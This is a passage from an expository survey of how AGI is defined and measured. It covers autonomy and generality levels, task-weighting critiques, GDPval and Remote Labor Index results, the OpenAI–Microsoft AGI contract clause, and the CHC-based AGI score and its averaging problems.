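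Autonomy has a separate scale, also from 0 to 5. At level 0, people do everything themselves. At level 1, AI is a tool, such as a grammar checker, that automates small parts of a task under full human control. At level 2, it is a consultant that does substantial work, such as summarising documents, but only when someone calls on it. At level 3, it is a collaborator that works with a person as an equal. At level 4, it is an expert that leads while people guide it or do parts of the work. At level 5, it is a fully autonomous agent.

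The two scales are separate because a system that can act autonomously need not be used that way. A hospital might use a Virtuoso AGI only as a consultant, for safety. People can also let a system act alone before it is good enough. Morris and colleagues expected full autonomy, level 5, to require Virtuoso AGI or better. The programming agents of 2026 can work for hours without a prompt, but that alone does not make them counterexamples, because level 5 also assumes that a system does what people intend without constant oversight and knows when to consult them.

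### Generality in degrees

Two columns are too few for Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. They argue that generality comes in degrees, and that forecasting an agent's effects requires knowing how general it is. Above a zero level for systems that cannot do any task, they distinguish five:

- G.1: the agent masters one task and cannot transfer its ability even to closely related ones. AlphaGo is their example.
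- G.2: it masters a set of closely related tasks, as Waymo's self-driving cars do with driving and navigation.
- G.3: it works across several domains that need different abilities, such as language, logic and creativity. They put ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools here.
- G.4: it works across most domains of human cognitive tasks.
- G.5: it can do all human cognitive tasks in every domain.

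This scale separates a Go program from a self-driving car, while Google DeepMind's grid classes both as narrow. It is less helpful for language models. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools one step above ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy, power to affect its environment and the complexity of its goals, but they place both systems at G.3. An agent could become much broader and still be rated G.3.

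Whether a system reaches G.4 depends on how the tester divides human work into domains. If each programming language counts as a domain and medicine counts as one more, a good programming agent will look close to general. The levels also refer to "mastery" without specifying a standard, so a tester would still need percentiles like those in *Levels of AGI*. Morris and colleagues could accept most of the objection, because they too define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard, though their two columns capture that range only crudely.

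### What "human-level" leaves open

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) goes further and argues that "human-level intelligence" cannot define AGI at all. People differ in ability, education, culture and access to tools, and nobody has settled which tasks count or how much weight each should get. Majumdar adds that even an agreed human baseline would not represent general ability, because people are good at what their surroundings demand and bad at much else, such as large-scale arithmetic.

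Majumdar's alternative makes every choice explicit. For a finite list of tasks, the score of an agent A is

score(A) = Σ μ(τ) × Π(τ, A, B)

Here τ is a task and μ(τ) is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. Π is the agent's performance on the task, and B is the agent's budget of computing power, memory, practice, time and tools. A claim that A is AGI has no definite meaning until someone specifies them.

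Whether an agent outscores a person can depend on how much weight each task gets. Suppose a person scores 0.7 on both written work and negotiation, while an agent scores 0.9 on written work and 0.3 on negotiation. If written work has 80% of the weight, the agent scores 0.78 overall and beats the person. If the weights are equal, it scores 0.60 and loses. They tie when written work has two thirds of the weight, but their abilities don't determine what the weight should be.

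Majumdar is therefore right that "human-level" is incomplete by itself. But the weights matter only because the agent is better at one task and worse at the other. If it did at least as well as every person on every task, it would score at least as high as anyone under any weights. People would still have to agree on the list of tasks, but not on how to weight them. The objection applies most strongly to systems with jaggedness, meaning very uneven ability, such as current ones.

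The point about human limitations is a weaker objection, because a definition can use human abilities as a yardstick without assuming that humans can solve every possible problem. Burnell and colleagues do this by specifying a sample of adults and giving them the same tests as the AI. Their choice of adults is a convention, like the choice of the metre as a unit of length.

Majumdar also argues that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a system stop qualifying as AGI. How worrying this is depends on what "small" means. If performance runs from 0 to 1, replacing 1% of the tasks changes the average by at most 0.01, so only a system close to the threshold could stop qualifying. But if every task changes slightly, such as by being reworded, a brittle system might fail nearly all of them. Testers can check for this brittleness by rewording the tasks.

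Majumdar also shows that no computable procedure can correctly decide, for every possible agent, whether it is AGI. The proof uses reasoning like that of Rice's theorem, which rules out a program that could infallibly answer any such question about the behaviour of all other programs. Software companies still test their products despite that theorem, and testers can likewise gather strong evidence about one AI system on a stated set of tasks. None of these results shows that AGI is impossible to build.

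### Judging the definitions themselves

Someone still has to make the choices, and the result can affect contracts, investment and regulation. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, proposed a framework in June 2026 for judging whether a definition is fit for public verdicts on AGI. It gives each definition a high, partial or low mark on five criteria:

- Testability: competent people could agree on whether a system had passed.
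- Generality: the system must cover a range of different domains, fixed in advance, or cope with conditions for which nobody prepared it.
- Autonomy: the definition makes clear whether the system must set its own goals or may simply respond to prompts.
- Comparator: the definition names a precise standard or group of people.
- Stability: the same rule would give comparable results later. Any changes must leave a record and apply only to future results.

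| Type of definition | Testability | Generality | Autonomy | Comparator | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than humans at chosen tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economically valuable work | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| A battery of mental abilities | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
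| Efficiency at learning new skills | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

*Levels of AGI* gets only a partial mark for testability because it does not supply tests. None of the definitions gets a high mark for stability. The learning-based one loses marks because its creators replaced their first set of puzzles, ARC-AGI, with a harder set. They did this openly, with numbered versions, but scores on the two sets are not directly comparable. Replacing a test that has become too easy helps researchers assess new systems but makes it harder to measure how much those systems have improved on old ones.

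Aguilera Briones adds a separate set of questions about power: who wrote the definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies that a system has passed, whether outsiders can verify or appeal the verdict, and who may change the rule. Aguilera Briones does not score definitions on these questions, because a company can profit from a good definition.

The framework's test case is the claim that generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only the first type of definition supported the claim. The work-based definition gave no clear answer without evidence that AI was replacing workers, and the other three did not support the claim. Newer systems might get different verdicts, but the claim would still have the weakness that whoever makes it can choose the "many" tasks after seeing the results.

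The marks are one researcher's judgement, and Aguilera Briones acknowledges that independent evaluators still need to try the framework. The lowest-marked definition is the researcher's reconstruction of a common view, which makes it easier to mark down than a definition whose author could defend it. The marks also apply to only one purpose. Someone who wants an early warning of danger might prefer a definition that sometimes gives false alarms, even though false alarms would be a serious fault in a contract.

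### When two different dates can both be right

Forecasters who agree on all eight choices can still be predicting different events. Sarma and colleagues at RAND separate three stages. A capability exists when the first system has it, probably inside the company that built the system. It is deployed when people build it into widely used products or ways of working. Social transformation begins when the capability has large, measurable effects on things like productivity, jobs or national security.

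Computer scientists usually forecast the first stage and economists the third. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both could be right if a gap of about 15 years is plausible.

Such a gap looks plausible because productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories adopted electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but that figure measures how quickly people tried a product. The slow part of electrification was reorganising work around the new technology. Sarma and colleagues also suggest that sufficiently capable AI could help to deploy itself, which would shorten the gap.

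The stages limit which forecasts can be consistent. A capability cannot transform society before it exists, so anyone who gives a 50% chance that the capability will transform society by 2035 must give at least a 50% chance that it will exist by then. This holds only if both forecasts concern the same capability, because less general systems could disrupt the job market, or help someone carry out a cyberattack, before any system meets a definition of AGI.

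The relevant date depends on the decision. Sarma and colleagues argue that safety measures should be tied to the first stage, because a dangerous capability can do harm before it is widely available. They think labour and education policy can wait for signs of the third stage. In policy exercises in 2024, participants' recommendations varied widely with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

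Different definitions do not explain every disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training and the same data often reach very different conclusions about timing, even when they use the same definition. Asking both forecasters for a date for each stage would show whether they disagree about more than the definition. If the economist also expects the capability by 2030, the two agree about the technology. A date of 2042 would mean they disagree about how fast AI is improving, and a shared definition would only make that disagreement clearer.

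## Definitions based on economically valuable work

Some definitions judge AI by the paid work it could do. The best known is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Nearly all of its terms can be interpreted in more than one way, but it sounds more concrete than "AI that can do what people can do" because records already exist of who does which work and what it costs.

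### The charter's wording

"Highly autonomous" rules out a system that needs an expert to plan the work and correct each step, but it leaves unclear how much help short of that is allowed.

The definition refers to "systems" in the plural, so it could cover a thousand narrow programs, each better than people at one trade, that together outperform humans at most paid work even though none of them is general. This difference matters to a researcher who wants to know whether anyone has built a general intelligence, though it might not matter to an employer.

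"Outperform" means doing better than people, not just equalling them. It could refer to quality, speed or cost. A program that translates slightly worse than a professional, at a hundredth of the cost, outperforms the professional on cost but not on quality.

The word "humans" leaves it unclear which people the system must outperform. Workers who use AI would be very hard to outperform, since they could adopt the system's answer whenever they saw that it was better than their own.

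"Economically valuable work" usually means paid work, although unpaid work such as cooking for one's family has economic value too. Unlike many later definitions, OpenAI's charter does not limit the work to cognitive tasks, so building, cleaning and nursing all count. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI more loosely as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", with no mention of work or autonomy.

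### Most of what?

"Most" presumably means more than half, but half of the tasks, half of the hours and half of the wages can be very different amounts of work. In an invented economy with 100 kinds of task, 1,000 hours of work a week and a weekly wage bill of $25,000, "most" could mean more than 50 kinds of task, more than 500 hours or more than $12,500 in wages.

| Work | Kinds of task | Hours a week | Hourly wage | Weekly wages | Does AI outperform people? |
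|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and letters | 30 | 200 | $20 | $4,000 | Yes |
| Programming and design | 30 | 200 | $50 | $10,000 | Yes |
| Care and cleaning | 10 | 400 | $15 | $6,000 | No |
| Building and repairs | 30 | 200 | $25 | $5,000 | No |

The AI system outperforms people at 60% of the kinds of task, which account for 56% of wages but only 40% of hours worked. It therefore counts as AGI if work is measured by tasks or wages, but not if it is measured by hours.

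Counting tasks is the least reliable method. If a statistician split care and cleaning into 50 kinds of task instead of 10, the AI's share of tasks would drop from 60% to 43%, while its share measured by hours or wages would stay the same. Weighting by wages has a different bias, because it counts an hour of programming more than three times as much as an hour of care.

Surveys of AI researchers avoid the problem with questions about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which requires machines to handle every task, and full automation of labor (FAOL), which requires them to handle every occupation.

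### When people move to other work

Suppose employers in the invented economy now give all the office work to AI, at a total cost of $1,000 a week. The office workers spend their 400 freed hours on other work, 300 on care and cleaning and 100 on building and repairs, at the old wages. People now earn $18,000 a week in total. The economy therefore spends $19,000 a week on work, about 5% of it on AI.

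Under two readings of "economically valuable work", a kind of work counts for less the more completely AI takes it over. If the term means work valued at its current price, the share at which the AI outperforms people has fallen from 56% to 5%, though the AI has lost no ability. If it means the work people still do for pay, the AI now outperforms them at none of it.

One remedy is to fix the list of work and its wages at a particular date. The AI's share then stays at 56%. Statisticians who measure inflation face a similar choice between pricing what people used to buy and pricing what they buy now. But a fixed list goes out of date. Most American workers farmed in 1800, so by a list from that year, tractors and combine harvesters outperform humans at most work. They would fail to qualify as AGI only because the definition also requires systems to be "highly autonomous".

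Updating the list every year has the opposite fault. Suppose that each year AI takes over a fifth of the work people are still paid to do, spread evenly across the list, and people move into the remaining work. AI never takes over more than 20% of the current year's list, but after four years it has taken over 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, of the original work. Two forecasters who agreed on all of this could still disagree about whether AGI had arrived if one used the original list and the other the latest one.

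New kinds of work complicate both methods. People might find jobs that hardly exist today, which a list from 2018 would miss. A strict reading of the charter would require a system to take up new work as it appears, at least as well as people do.

### How GDPval measures professional work

OpenAI has built a test, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), that comes fairly close to the charter's definition, at least for office work. *GDPval* covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. They are the mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages in each sector. An occupation counted as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, after weighting for relevance, importance and frequency.

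Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a legal document. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared a model's product with the human-made one without being told which was which. The usual score is the percentage of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

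The best model in the original paper, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. By April 2026, scores had reached 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5*.

Later results use Elo ratings, a system from chess that ranks players by their results against one another. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives ratings on a variant called GDPval-AA v2 of about 1,760 for Claude Fable 5, 1,748 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1,494 for GPT-5.5. On the usual Elo scale, the gap between the two OpenAI models means the newer one should win about 81% of their comparisons. OpenAI lists no rating for a human professional, so the figures do not show how far either model is ahead of people.

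OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September 2026 model, does not include a GDPval score. It reports that the model scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional workflows in 55 fields, up from 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The 84.9% score on GDPval does not show that AI already outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The score includes ties, which "outperform" excludes, and it covers too little of the economy. Workers in the 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, less than a third of all American wages, so even a perfect score would not establish "most" by wages. Within those occupations, GDPval tests only work done on a computer, such as writing nursing notes, and not physical work such as turning a patient over in bed.

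GDPval also uses the same number of tasks for every occupation, so its score counts tasks rather than hours or wages. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) adds 83 tasks from 36 more occupations, including environmental scientists and purchasing managers. The new tasks are more demanding, with a median of six reference files per task, compared with one in GDPval. The broader sample is still not weighted by each occupation's share of the economy.

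### From a task to a job

A GDPval request contains everything the model needs to know. In real work, much of the difficulty is finding out what the client wants, which files matter and whether the task is worth doing. Patwardhan and colleagues tested part of this difficulty by cutting the requests to 42% of their original length on average. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. GDPval also leaves out tasks that depend on talking to other people, on proprietary software or on extensive unwritten knowledge.

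The need to check a model's work reduces its value too. Suppose a professional tries a model once, reviews the result and does the task again from scratch if the result is not good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w) × H

Here M is the model's working time, R is the review time, w is the model's win rate and H is the time the professional would need alone. On the 220 tasks, H averaged 404 minutes and R averaged 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39%, so the expected time for the whole process was 360 minutes. Although GPT-5 worked about 90 times as fast as the professional, the process was only 1.12 times as fast as doing the work without AI. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of comparisons, the process took longer than doing the work without AI.

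The formula probably understates the time saved a little because, as Patwardhan and colleagues point out, people get quicker at reviewing and a second attempt with a better prompt is more likely to succeed. Still, if the review kept taking 109 minutes, a model that never lost a comparison would make the professional only about 3.6 times as fast. A larger speedup would require a system whose work people can trust without checking, which is closer to what "highly autonomous" suggests.

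How far people can trust a model's work depends on how serious its mistakes are. When GPT-5 lost a comparison with a human professional, other professionals most often rated its work as acceptable but worse than the human's. They rated about 29% of these failures as bad or catastrophic, including about 3% as catastrophic, a category for errors such as making a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud.

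An accountant might produce 20 pieces of work like these each month. A model with GPT-5.5's score would lose three of the 20 comparisons. If 29% of its losses were unusable, as with GPT-5, it would deliver about one unusable piece a month. The employer would not know which one, so someone would have to check all 20, which would take about 36 hours at GDPval's average review time. That may be well worth doing, but it does not amount to replacing the accountant.

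The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, is closer to a test of whole jobs. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers completed for pay, including animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project took a person more than 11 hours. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent in the first results, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

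GPT-5 succeeded on under 2% of those projects, although it had won 39% of comparisons on GDPval. Both results are for the same model, so the gap must come from the work and the way people judged it. The freelance projects are longer than GDPval's tasks, and many need video, sound or three-dimensional design, where an agent can easily produce a broken file. The Remote Labor Index is not representative of the economy either, since most people do not work in fields such as animation. Its first scores are too old to describe the agents of 2026, but they remain good evidence that a high score on short, well-specified tasks does not guarantee success on complete projects.

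### Work that AI has replaced

Employment records avoid the problem of choosing test tasks, but they reflect many influences besides AI. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford analysed American payroll data and found that, among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. They found no such fall among older workers in the same occupations. One would expect this pattern if AI could do the routine work that firms give to beginners, but a much larger fall if it had taken over most of the work in those occupations.

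Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found even smaller effects in Denmark. They linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records up to 2024, and ruled out average effects larger than about 1% on earnings or hours. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working time.

Both studies cover chatbots and early coding assistants, so they provide little evidence about how newer agents are affecting employment. But they show that millions of people can use a technology at work for two years while total employment barely changes. These records show nothing close to AGI if the term means that AI has replaced most work, but if it means that AI could do most work, employment records may not reflect it until years later.

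### AGI as a contract term

For several years, a great deal of money depended on how OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to the company. Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). This gave OpenAI a financial reason to say that AGI had arrived and Microsoft a reason to deny it.

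The charter's wording was too vague to settle such a dispute. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between the companies added a financial threshold. In the passage Willison quotes, AGI requires systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the threshold as added to a requirement that the systems outperform humans at most commercially valuable work. The companies had not published the agreement, so outsiders could not check which account was more accurate.

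Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but it doesn't directly measure what a system can do. A total of $100 billion is about 3% of what workers in GDPval's 44 occupations earn in a year, so a company might make that much from products that fall far short of doing most work. It might also build a system that can do nearly everything and earn very little, because rivals sell equally good systems at close to cost. Because the definition refers to the "ability to generate" profits, someone would also have to estimate profits that OpenAI had not yet made.

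In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure so that OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim, according to Microsoft (2025). The announcement did not give the definition the panel would use. On February 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft confirmed in a joint statement that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged.

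Two months later the companies amended the agreement again. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the AGI clause is gone, and Willison concludes the same but adds "as far as I can tell". The companies' own announcements show more exactly what happened to the clause.

| Term | October 2025 | April 27, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, whatever OpenAI's technology achieves, up to a total cap |
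| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, with exclusive rights until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Access to OpenAI's models through cloud providers | Only through Microsoft's Azure until AGI | Through any provider |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |

The April 27 statements from Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI (2026) list the same terms, and neither mentions AGI or the panel. The clause no longer has its main commercial effects, because a declaration of AGI would not end the revenue payments and there is no exclusivity left for it to end. The companies have not said that they abolished the panel, and it could still matter for the research methods if that part of the 2025 agreement remains in force.

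OpenAI had already begun to play down the term. In August 2025, while the contract still depended on AGI, chief executive Sam Altman called it "not a super useful term", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless then make it the linchpin*. He and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki preferred to aim for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In April 2026, OpenAI published new principles, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes as less concerned with AGI than the 2018 charter.

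### Are economic criteria a good choice?

The main argument for economic criteria is that the evidence comes from outside the laboratory. A developer can train a model for a well-known exam, but customers who get bad work will complain, ask for their money back or hire someone else. Customers also judge things that tests tend to miss, such as whether a report arrived on time and answered the question the client should have asked. A definition based on work is also more relevant than one based on puzzles to governments that want to know when to prepare for large changes in employment.

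Market evidence can also be misleading. An AI company with rich investors can sell its product below cost, so that AI looks cheaper than human labour when it is not. An employer can blame AI for layoffs it would have made anyway. These distortions are easier to detect over several years than over several months, which is a serious drawback for a definition that people want to use quickly.

Critics object that economic results depend on more than the AI's abilities. If the law requires a human pharmacist to approve every prescription, pharmacists keep their jobs however good the software is. If parliament repealed that law, the same software could replace them the next day, but it would be odd to say that the software had become AGI because the law changed. Prices cause a similar problem. An agent that costs $10 an hour is cheaper than a clerk in Zurich but more expensive than one in Dhaka,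 and whether it is AGI should hardly depend on where it is used.

Defenders can reply that the charter uses the word "outperform", not "replace". On that reading, the pharmacist's legal protection is irrelevant, and a tester can set the same cost limit everywhere or ignore cost. This answers the objection but gives up much of the original advantage, because market data can't show how well software would do a job that the law forbids it to do. Testers then have to rely on something like GDPval. Patwardhan and colleagues openly accept this trade-off, treating adoption and economic growth as lagging indicators and measuring ability directly to get an earlier answer.

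Some work is valuable partly because a person does it. Parents may want a human teacher, and concertgoers may want to watch a human violinist, even if a machine plays better. An AI cannot provide that part of the value, however capable it is. This is a stronger objection to definitions that require AI to do all work than to those that require only "most" work, which leave room for a good deal of work of this kind.

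A long trial would keep many of the advantages of economic evidence. Agents could do whole jobs alongside human employees for six months, in occupations where the law allows it, and deal with real clients who judge the results. The organisers would choose the occupations in proportion to hours or wages on a stated date. Such a trial would be expensive, and the model being tested could be superseded before the trial ended. If it had started with GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI would have announced two newer flagship models before the six months were over.

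## Definitions based on a battery of mental abilities

Some definitions of AGI count a system as general if it matches people on a broad set of mental abilities, whatever its economic value. They borrow a method from psychologists, who use short tests of separate abilities, such as memory and reasoning, to explain why a person struggles at school or work. A long trial in real jobs would show whether an AI agent can do the work, but tests of separate abilities might better explain why it failed.

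The best-known set of abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, which combines the work of the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It is based on a statistical method called factor analysis. Researchers give many tests to many people and calculate how strongly the scores on each pair of tests are correlated. For example, people with large vocabularies also tend to know many facts, and people who are good at rotating shapes in their heads tend to be good at picturing folded paper. Researchers use factor analysis to group such tests, and they treat each group as evidence of one underlying ability.

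The theory has three levels. The bottom level contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as finding the rule behind a pattern. The middle level contains broad abilities, including fluid reasoning, which people use on unfamiliar problems, and crystallised knowledge, which is what they have already learned. The top level is general intelligence, or *g*, which the theory includes because people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on the others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that a single factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores.

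### The AGI score

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a "well-educated adult". They chose ten abilities based on CHC theory and gave each a maximum of 10 percentage points. A system must score 100% to count as AGI.

| Ability | Examples of what a system has to do | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
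|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Answer questions on science, history, culture and everyday life | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find a fact in a document, write a paragraph, correct typing errors | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solve logic puzzles, find rules, plan a trip, work out what someone else believes | 0 | 7 |
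| Working memory | Reorder a short list, compare sounds, follow a long video | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall yesterday's conversation, apply a format agreed earlier in the week | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Think of many uses for a pencil, avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise and produce images, rotate shapes, notice impossible events in a video | 0 | 4 |
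| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech, speak naturally, repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Read, calculate, react to a signal and move a pointer quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The score for each ability is capped, so GPT-5 gets no extra credit for knowing more than any educated adult. Physical skills don't count. The definition specifies tasks instead of a fixed set of questions. Anyone can test a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time, and publish their own estimate of its score. The lack of fixed questions makes it harder for developers to train systems for the test, but two careful testers may get different totals.

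The standard is higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything in the battery, which a college degree does not guarantee. Many graduates would lose points on calculus, for example. No one has published total scores for any group of people, so we don't know how far above GPT-5's 57% a typical graduate would score.

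### Where GPT-5 lost points

GPT-5's lowest scores were zero for long-term memory storage and 3 out of 10 for speed. It scored 4 each for working memory, memory retrieval and visual processing.

GPT-5's speed score is low partly because the battery divides speed into ten equal parts. The model got full marks for reading, writing and arithmetic, and nothing for the other seven, which include reaction time and control of a mouse pointer. In memory retrieval, it got 4 of the 6 points for producing ideas fluently but none of the 4 for avoiding invented facts. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, report that it invented answers to more than 30% of questions on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts taken without internet access.

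Khoja, a co-author of the definition, and Hiscott think ordinary research and engineering can close most of the gaps. For vision, they cite a spatial reasoning test on which GPT-4o scored 43.8%, GPT-5 70.8% and people 88.9% on average. They add that leading models score 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when they get the puzzles as text descriptions, which suggests their difficulty is more in perceiving the puzzles than in reasoning about them. The exception is long-term memory storage, which they expect to need a breakthrough about as important as the first reasoning models of 2024.

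Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance that one will do so by the end of 2030. In a later note on his article with Hiscott, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast. A straight line through the two published totals happens to reach 95% in the second half of 2028. But at least 12 of the 30 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5 were a one-time gain from adding the ability to work with images and sound, which the GPT-4 system in the comparison lacked entirely.

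In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website, and nobody appears to have published a total for any 2026 model. Other tests give only a rough idea of what has changed. GPT-5.5 scored 85.0% on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which suggests it would get more points for reasoning than GPT-5. However, *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles* also describes it as more likely to state incorrect answers confidently, so it may still miss the points for avoiding invented facts.

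### The averaging problem

The AGI score is the arithmetic mean of ten ability scores, each from 0 to 100%. A system with 100% on nine abilities and zero on long-term memory storage therefore gets 90%, even though it could not learn a new colleague's name. Hendrycks and colleagues use this example and compare the system's condition to amnesia. They warn that a total can hide such failures and recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

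The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. The same system then gets zero, because at least one of its scores is zero.

The two averages reflect different assumptions about generality. The arithmetic mean treats abilities as substitutes, so ten more points in mathematics make up for ten fewer in memory. The geometric mean treats every ability as necessary and depends on proportional improvement, so raising the weakest ability from 10% to 20% increases the score as much as raising the strongest from 50% to 100%.

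Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, combines these views in one formula. For scores s₁ to sₙ, each between 0 and 1, the generalised mean is

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

M(p) is the arithmetic mean at p = 1, approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and is the harmonic mean at p = −1, which weak scores pull down even more. Fourati's coherence measure is the average of M(p) over p from −1 to 1. If a system has the same score on all ten abilities, M(p) equals that score for every p, but if its scores are uneven, M(p) falls as p falls.

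| Average | View of generality | Nine abilities at 100%, one at zero | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Strengths make up for weaknesses | 90% | 57% |
| Geometric mean | Every ability is necessary | 0% | 0% |
| Harmonic mean | The weakest abilities largely determine the result | 0% | 0% |
| Coherence measure | Strengths make up for weaknesses only to some extent, so the measure averages over several views | About 38% | About 24% |

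GPT-4 scores 7% on the coherence measure. Fourati uses 58% as GPT-5's arithmetic mean, one point more than the published total, but this makes little difference.

How to handle zeros matters much more. The formula involves dividing by zero when p is negative and a score is zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with 0.000001. This greatly affects the geometric mean of the ten scores, because the tenth root of 0.000001 is 0.25. As a result, Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, when the true value is zero. Replacing zeros with 1% instead seems no less reasonable for a test this imprecise, and it would raise GPT-5's coherence score from about 24% to about 36%.

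The measure is also very sensitive to small improvements in the worst ability. Fourati considers a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on long-term memory storage but is otherwise unchanged. Its arithmetic mean would be only 3 points higher, at 60%, but its coherence score would more than double, to about 54%. Fourati regards this as a strength because fixing a bottleneck can improve a whole system. That may be true of memory, but the formula would give the same increase if any other ability, including auditory processing, rose from zero to 30%.

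Fourati supports the measure by comparing it with other tests. GPT-5's coherence score of 24% is closer than 58% to the 10–18% that versions of the model scored on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak evidence, because the percentage of puzzles solved and the percentage of human ability are different quantities. The match also looks unlikely to last, because a system with no long-term memory storage can't score more than about 38% for coherence, however good it is at everything else. GPT-5.5 scored 85% on the puzzles, so if its memory score were still zero, its puzzle score would be far above its coherence score.

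Strict averages also depend on how finely the tester divides the abilities, because with enough subdivisions almost anyone would score zero on at least one. GPT-5 got 7 out of 10 for on-the-spot reasoning, and one of the three points it lost was for failing to work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback. When Fourati applies a weighted geometric mean to the parts of this ability, the score falls from 70% to 19%.

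A deaf professor would score zero for auditory processing, which would make the geometric mean of all her scores zero. This seems a decisive objection to treating every ability in the battery as necessary for general intelligence. An arithmetic mean would not reduce her overall score to zero, but a rule that requires 100% would still exclude her. Memory is different, because someone who could not retain anything new would struggle in almost every job. A better rule might require a minimum score for abilities like memory but allow a system to lack some of the senses.

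### Equal weights

Hendrycks and colleagues say they gave all ten abilities the same weight to prioritise breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. If each weight could range from 5% to 20%, GPT-5's total could be anywhere from 41% to 76%. The claim that it was about halfway to AGI in 2025 therefore depends heavily on the weighting, although its score of zero for memory would be the same under any weights.

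The weights matter less near the top of the scale, because a system with full marks gets 100% whatever the weights are. Khoja's threshold of 95% also rules out the system with amnesia, since with equal weights a system can exceed 95% only if it gets more than half the points for every ability.

### Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind avoid a single total. Their 2026 framework has eight basic faculties:

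- Perception: taking in and processing information from the senses or from text.
- Generation: producing text, speech, movements or computer commands.
- Attention: concentrating on what matters.
- Learning: acquiring knowledge and skills.
- Memory: keeping and retrieving information over time.
- Reasoning: drawing valid conclusions.
- Metacognition: monitoring and controlling one's own thinking.
- Executive functions: planning, suppressing unhelpful responses and switching between ways of thinking.

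Two further faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

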